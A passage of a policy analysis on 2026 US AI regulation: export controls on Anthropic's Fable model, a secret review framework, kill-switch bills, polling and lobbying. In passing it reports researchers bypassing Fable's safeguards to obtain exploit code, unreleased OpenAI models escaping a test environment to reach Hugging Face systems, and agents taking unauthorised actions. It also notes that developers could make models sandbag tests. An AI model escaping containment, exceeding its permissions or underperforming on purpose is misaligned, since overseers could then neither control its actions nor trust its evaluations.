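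It is uncertain whether the law allows such a letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted people from every country and named no military-intelligence use. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but they don't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

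The government could reply that a foreign company might put huge numbers of questions to Fable and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is probably not enough, because the rules exclude the machine-readable form of software from deemed exports even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found that theory arguable and the legal framework "facially plausible". But the theory would justify controlling dangerous answers more easily than controlling all use of the model. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to foreigners'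 remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

### What the government knew about Fable

The letter gave no details of the danger. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

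In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it repeated the tests on older and weaker models, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. If those results are right, the export control only denied foreign hackers capabilities they could get elsewhere, including from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the claim is specific enough that the government could have rebutted it with its own tests.

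Sacks described the danger as far greater, saying the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after it refused. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a third explanation from a single source. Officials reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with it.

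The factual dispute rests on a disagreement about when to control a model at all, which Hoefer describes. One approach restricts a model only if it lets an attacker do something that other available tools do not. The other restricts any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if competitors have it too. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Fable should have stayed on sale under the first approach, but those tests hardly matter under the second. The second approach lets officials act before a new ability spreads, which matters because nobody can recall it afterwards. It is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so the second approach could justify restricting almost all of them.

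### Two releases with government approval

On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

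Anthropic also committed to give government officials earlier access to models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Most of these commitments resemble the review in the June order, which was supposed to be optional. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

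OpenAI went through a milder version at the same time. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned a general launch, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government approved each customer. OpenAI described its co-operation as voluntary but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the arrangement should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

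Anthropic received a legal order three days after a public launch, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request before its launch. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model against the government's wishes, so its agreement is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The order gave officials until 1 August to complete the benchmark and the voluntary framework for developers. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

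Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued several federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages in mid-September and passed them to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything. The two sides then reached an agreement on producing records, but in early November the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

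Some secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them deliberately. But the June order classifies only the benchmark. Officials could publish the rest of the framework, such as how they choose partners, how long each stage lasts and how a company can challenge a decision, without revealing any test questions. By Stigler's standard, they are keeping more secret than they need to.

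The framework also favours companies that already have access. The order directs agencies to design it "with AI developers" and mentions no consumer groups or independent researchers. Large developers saw the framework in advance while open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

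An article in Just Security predicted this sort of outcome in June. If a few large developers help decide who gets the newest models first, they can strengthen their own position and borrow the government's authority, much as oil refiners benefited from import quotas in Stigler's theory of regulation. The theory does not fully fit the events, because OpenAI and Anthropic both objected to how officials were using their new influence. The two companies might still prefer a process they can negotiate in private to a public one that also binds them.

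### What the review covers

The order concentrates on cyberattacks. The unpublished framework might go further, but the order gives it no other risk to measure.

| Risk | Federal measures since June 2026 | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Classified benchmark and early government access | Developers' own tests and safeguards |
| Theft of models | A stated aim of the order, with government help to secure data centres under NSPM-11 | California's frontier law and company security |
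| Use by foreigners | Export controls for 18 days, and a government say over early partners | Companies' own limits on where they sell |
| Help with biological weapons | Nothing in the order | Voluntary government tests and state frontier laws |
| Models that act against their developers' wishes | Nothing in the order | Developers' tests and state frontier laws |
| Consumer harm and discrimination | Nothing in the order | General consumer and civil rights law |

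Two days before the export letter, Amodei had called for compulsory outside tests of four risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The order deals with one of these risks.

In July, during an internal test by OpenAI, unreleased models escaped their restricted environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into another company's network, but not whether it will do so unasked. The government's 30 days also come shortly before a model goes to outside partners, so they offer little protection while the developer is still testing it.

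Another gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In early August the administration told leading companies that the framework would not cover these models. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner (*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, 2026). Users can modify an open model in thousands of ways after its release, so a test of the original soon goes out of date. Oktenli argued that the government should instead test deployed systems, together with the tools and networks they can reach.

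That is a good reason to repeat the tests, but not to skip the first one. A model that can carry out a serious attack before release will usually keep that ability in at least some later versions. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable within hours, but no one can withdraw an open model's files once people have copied them. Review before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, although it would cost small developers proportionally more.

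### From safety to security

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 2026 order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, addressed matters such as aligning AI with human values. The 2026 order focuses on threats such as cyberattacks and on protecting critical infrastructure.

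Britain and the United States had already renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When Lutnick announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation, but a year later his department took Fable off the market on national security grounds.

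The institutes' new names don't fully describe their work. The British change moved attention away from bias but kept work on dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. Britain's institute still studies how people might lose control of AI, and in the summer of 2026 it reported that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. CAISI has continued the voluntary pre-release testing that began in 2024, and Anthropic reported that its researchers found Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

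The June measures both strengthened and redirected US regulation. No federal rule had previously given the government a role in deciding when a frontier model reached the public, so the measures gave people some protection against cyberattacks. The June order did not replace any federal test for discrimination or misaligned behaviour. But officials and skilled evaluators are scarce, and the order assigns them to the harms that worry security agencies most, leaving fewer to work on other harms.

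### Caution and its critics

Defenders of the June controls can point out that a cyberattack on a power grid or payment network would be hard to reverse, and that a credible company had warned officials. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepted that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern, but said it could also have been misguided or disproportionate. The Center for American Progress's critical account, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, conceded that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models.

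Critics replied that the controls harmed network defenders as well as possible attackers. Security experts wrote in an open letter, quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders". The American and British governments had also examined Fable before its launch. A pause of a few days to check Amazon's report would have been easy to defend, but to justify keeping the models offline for 18 days, the government needed evidence that they gave attackers capabilities they didn't already have, and it never published any.

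Others think the policy amounts to licensing without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, and that "the administration itself" did not seem to know either. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called it an "almost vibes-based system". The administration can answer that its order expressly rules out a licence and that export controls rest on a law passed by Congress. Both points are true, but developers still cannot tell whether the government will halt a launch. A power to stop any launch has much the same effect as a licence, without the published criteria and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide.

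A harsher view is that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth welcomed the controls and wrote that they vindicated his decision to exclude the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Allies of the administration denied any connection, and several facts support them. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later, and Commerce lifted the controls fairly quickly. Hostility may help explain why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, but OpenAI's earlier co-operation explains the difference about as well.

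The remaining objection is that such controls help China. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls that strict rules on encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment encouraged foreign buyers to find other suppliers. He fears strict AI controls would do the same. He is also wary of unlimited exports, which he expects would end up in China and Russia.

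The delays were short. Fable was unavailable for 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. China's best models were some months behind, and Baidu had waited about half a year for government approval. Unpredictability probably did more damage than delay, because a foreign bank that builds its systems on an American model cannot plan for a sudden government letter restricting access. Clear domestic rules would reduce that risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also favour better domestic regulation, which they think need not harm competition. They do not believe that export controls can keep frontier AI from spreading.

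Securitisation theory explains how officials made these decisions better than industry capture does. They presented an urgent threat and acted overnight, outside the normal rulemaking procedure. But they relied on ordinary export law, so under Floyd's narrower definition the measure was exceptional more in how they used it than in its legal form. The security agencies' involvement is also unclear. The order gave the NSA a formal role, but a civilian department signed the letter, and no published document shows that the NSA or the Pentagon asked for it.

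### Bills to put review into law

Two bipartisan House bills introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would replace some of this discretion with a statute. The FRONTIER Act would also restrict state laws. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | Export controls of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
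|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Grounds | National security, with no published test | Imminent catastrophic risk | Catastrophic harm |
| Duties on developers | Obtain a licence before giving foreigners access | Outside assessments and transparency reports | Keep the ability to slow or shut down a model, and report incidents |

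The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and models above a certain computing threshold. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Unlike the June order, the bill would apply to a model that causes a catastrophe by any means, including one that acts without instructions. But it would give the shutdown decision to a department that also runs border enforcement and buys AI for it.

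The FRONTIER Act would leave the power with Commerce and add regular assessments, so officials would depend less on tips from competitors or investors. Some secrecy would remain, because the Act would exempt the assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that Protect Democracy used to seek the current framework (PolicyRisk, 2026). The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

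Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act focuses on everyday harm to consumers. The Congressional Research Service points to a separate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. In August, after further break-ins by AI agents, Lieu said Congress needed to get the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year". It had not become law by early December, and both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

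## Public concern, lobbying and campaign money

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had public opinion on their side. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities preferred safety rules to faster AI development, regardless of who paid for the poll. But few people seem to have based their vote on the issue, and the companies that the rules would bind had lobbyists and campaign money.

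### Safety rules or speed

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that had no obvious reason to want this result. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it to help the United States compete with China in technology.

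The question's wording probably increased support for the rules, though. "Maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist, and the question ties AI safety to data security, which hardly anyone opposes. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted, so the 80 per cent figure is not evidence of support for any particular law.

In the same survey, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 per cent must therefore have wanted both the lead and the rules, though opponents of state AI laws often present them as alternatives. When asked who should test AI systems before release, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company. The federal review of 2026 relies on government testers.

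Later polls had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. The group may have chosen questions that favour its position, but these results are close to Gallup's.

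### What a mention of China changes

In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The share preferring rapid progress was about twice that in Gallup's survey. The question's mention of China may have persuaded some people, but Gallup's figure would also have been 20 per cent if everyone who was unsure had chosen speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), based on 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that people still chose rules when the question mentioned the possibility of losing the lead to China.

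Opinion on weapons moved much more. Gallup's 2025 survey found that 39 per cent supported US development of autonomous weapons that use AI, while 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

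The public seems to find the argument from rivalry more persuasive when it supports something the armed forces want to buy than when a developer uses it against a disclosure law. This difference makes sense because having a similar weapon might deter a rival from using a new one, whereas it is harder to see how dropping a safety test at home would protect anyone from China.

People also gave competition a lower priority when they rated several aims separately. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same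 about competing with China.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about cooperating with other countries on AI than about safety rules. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act alone (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats chose one option, while six in ten Republicans chose the other.

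### Soldiers, police and the dispute with Anthropic

Americans trust the armed forces far more than they trust the legislators who oversee them. In Gallup's 2025 survey of confidence in institutions, 62 per cent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, 45 per cent in the police and 10 per cent in Congress. An agency that objects to a safety bill therefore starts with an advantage over the bill's sponsor. But the public does not support everything the military requests. In July 2026, YouGov found that 55 per cent opposed raising the defence budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, while 30 per cent supported it.

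Opinion on police surveillance depends heavily on whether the question mentions a warrant. When Pew asked in November 2021 about widespread police use of face recognition, 46 per cent thought it would be good for society and 27 per cent thought it would be bad. In a February 2026 poll, 70 per cent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Only the second question names a constitutional right, so the gap is weak evidence that opinion changed between the polls.

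The February poll, in a memo from the technology think tank ITIF (2026), also asked 1,976 adults about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Question | More favourable to Anthropic | More favourable to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| May AI companies bar uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 53% | 29% |
| Is penalising Anthropic government overreach, or necessary for national security? | 47% | 29% |
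| Should the government use emergency laws to force companies to comply? | 45% opposed | 35% in favour |

On each question, roughly a fifth of people gave neither answer. The interviews took place on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and two days before the government acted, so the second question was about a threat the government had not yet acted on. On weapons, 49 per cent supported research without deployment and only 21 per cent favoured deployment, a result closer to Anthropic's position than to a permanent ban.

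A poll for ARI (2026) on 6–8 March, after the government imposed its penalties, found that three-quarters of 2,200 adults supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. ARI had taken a side, since two of its leaders had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision.

### Support and votes

In September 2026 the possibility of AI escaping human control received much more public attention, and even leaders of frontier companies called for a slowdown. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed, from 63 per cent in a YouGov poll in late July to 64 per cent in an AP-NORC poll in late September, though differences between the two pollsters could hide a small shift.

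The surge may have strengthened existing worries, particularly among Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll on 18–21 September, reported that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's July poll, the figures were 68 and 56 per cent.

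In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Views of regulators seem to depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

Voters can support a rule without choosing a candidate because of it, and the September surge did not make AI one of the main issues of the election. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters'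 top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran.

Data centres may be an exception in some places. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72 per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A data centre's noise, land use and power demand affect one town, so its residents can organise more easily than people who each face a small risk from a frontier model. However, they may complain to legislators about the data centre without mentioning safety tests.

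Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 80 per cent of them, or 240,000, support an AI safety bill. If one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over it, the incumbent would lose 2,400 votes by opposing the bill. Now suppose a campaign group threatens to run advertisements about petrol prices if the incumbent votes for the bill, and that these would turn one voter in a hundred against the incumbent. Supporting the bill would then lose the incumbent 3,000 votes. An incumbent who cares only about re-election will therefore oppose the bill, even though 80 per cent of voters support it.

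However, the two threats are equal if 1.25 in every hundred supporters would change their vote. A modest rise in the number of people who care strongly can therefore matter more than a rise in general support from 80 to 90 per cent.

Public dislike of an industry does not always lead to regulation. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, draws a comparison with social media companies, which most Americans have viewed negatively for several years without substantial changes in regulation.

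### What companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying costs every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Older companies spend much more. Meta reported over $26 million for 2025, and Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons maker, usually spends more than $10 million a year.

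These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. Meta's include children's safety and privacy, and Lockheed's are mostly about aircraft and missiles. The reports list the bills and agencies involved, but do not show how much was spent on each or which side the company took. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 while OpenAI asked for relief from state rules, so adding their spending together would combine companies that disagree about state regulation.

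Even the larger sums are small compared with what is at stake. Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 cost about 1.5 per cent of the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. This fits Olson's account of firms with large stakes, but it also means that a firm's influence is hard to judge from a modest budget.

Lobbying reports leave out the security agencies, because military officers and civilian officials who brief legislators as part of their jobs do not register as lobbyists. Their salaries and travel appear in agency budgets, where nobody can separate spending on persuasion from spending on ordinary consultation.

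### Contracts and job moves

Military AI contracts are much larger than lobbying budgets, and some suppliers depend on them far more than others.

| Agreement | Supplier | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI agreements, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | $200 million each |
| Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse data and choose targets, as raised in 2025 | Palantir | About $1.3 billion |
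| Army software agreement, 2025 | Palantir | $10 billion over up to ten years |

A ceiling is the most an agency may spend, and actual orders can be much lower. Palantir, which builds data analysis software, received more than half of its revenue from governments in 2024. Anthropic was earning billions of dollars from other customers by the time it refused the Pentagon's terms. A supplier like Palantir has much more to lose than Anthropic from a quarrel with security agencies or a rule that limits what those agencies may do.

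National security buyers might also make AI safer. CNAS argues that governments and large companies tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often cannot judge a product's safety and do not bear all the harm it causes. Procurement could therefore reward developers for building reliable and secure models, though that would not protect people from surveillance.

People also move in both directions between government and the companies. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on China, left Congress and went to Palantir. Michael Obadal left the weapons company Anduril to become under secretary of the Army in 2025. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, to run its national security policy.

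In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time reserve officers. An army that knows little about AI needs such people, and former officials can teach a company what soldiers require. The same contacts give a supplier early knowledge of what the government wants and a chance to influence it. They do not guarantee favorable treatment, however, as Anthropic received the supply-chain designation despite having former officials of its own.

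### Campaign groups on both sides

Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The law lets it raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate groups for state elections.

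Supporters of safety laws organised in response. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm, Public First Action.

Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had announced, but far more than a civil liberties group could normally spend on AI. Because the safety side's best-known donor is a frontier developer, the contest is not simply between industry and the public. Anthropic may sincerely want rules, and it may also gain if they burden its competitors. In Oliver and Marwell's terms, the large group had found a member rich enough to act, but one whose interests differ from those of the other members.

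### How policy experts see the companies' influence

Spending figures don't capture the more informal ways of influencing officials. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied these through 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They asked each expert which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, then showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

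| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for research that needs expensive computing |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
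| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to famous chief executives |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping coverage that policymakers read |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

The experts worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the central idea of Stigler's theory. One of the three thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

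One AI ethics researcher described how companies can redirect regulation without mentioning an enemy. When attention goes to generated text and images, police, military and surveillance uses get less scrutiny, and developers can say those uses have nothing to do with them. A former congressional staff member compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. In both cases, the other side knows more and can produce more numbers.

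The study records what informed people believed but cannot measure how much any channel changed a law. Wei and colleagues found some participants through personal referrals and interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also predate the campaign groups of 2025 and the large military agreements, so experts would probably rank donations higher today.

### Evidence in public comments

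American agencies must usually invite public comment before adopting a rule, and critics have feared that companies use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of that idea on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had marked up by hand.

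Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many and relied more on legal and government sources, which suggests that companies may leave the formal argument to them. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little support for the theory that companies capture agencies with information.

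That conclusion is narrow. The study did not examine whether agencies changed their rules, and a company can influence an official with a single confidential test result and no citations. The study analysed 2,664 of 13,698 comments, after removing short submissions and mass campaigns. More than 8,000 of the short submissions came from individuals. The exclusions were reasonable for a study of evidence, but they removed most of the unorganised public from the sample.

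Comments can also affect only the decisions that officials open for comment, and neither NSPM-11 nor the June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a comment stage. Officials can disregard even the comments they request, as NIST did with the Clipper standard.

### What spending cannot prove

The theory that a few organised interests beat a large unorganised public fits the gap between the polls and federal law, but it fits less well with the divisions among those interests. AI companies have paid for campaigns against each other. Security agencies have also disagreed. For example, the Army's investigators supported more of the ROTOR Act than the Pentagon had. The public has sometimes prevailed, as when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.

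A match between spending and votes does not prove influence, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. A legislator may receive money because of a vote they would have cast anyway. Companies also spend more when strict rules look likely to pass, so lobbying could rise alongside stronger regulation even if every dollar went towards weakening it. When two sides spend heavily, their efforts may cancel out, making it look as if money had no effect.

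Better evidence comes from the order of events and from documents, such as a request for particular wording that later appears in a bill. It can also reveal influence that cost almost no money, such as the Pentagon's late objection to the ROTOR Act, which appears in no lobbying report.
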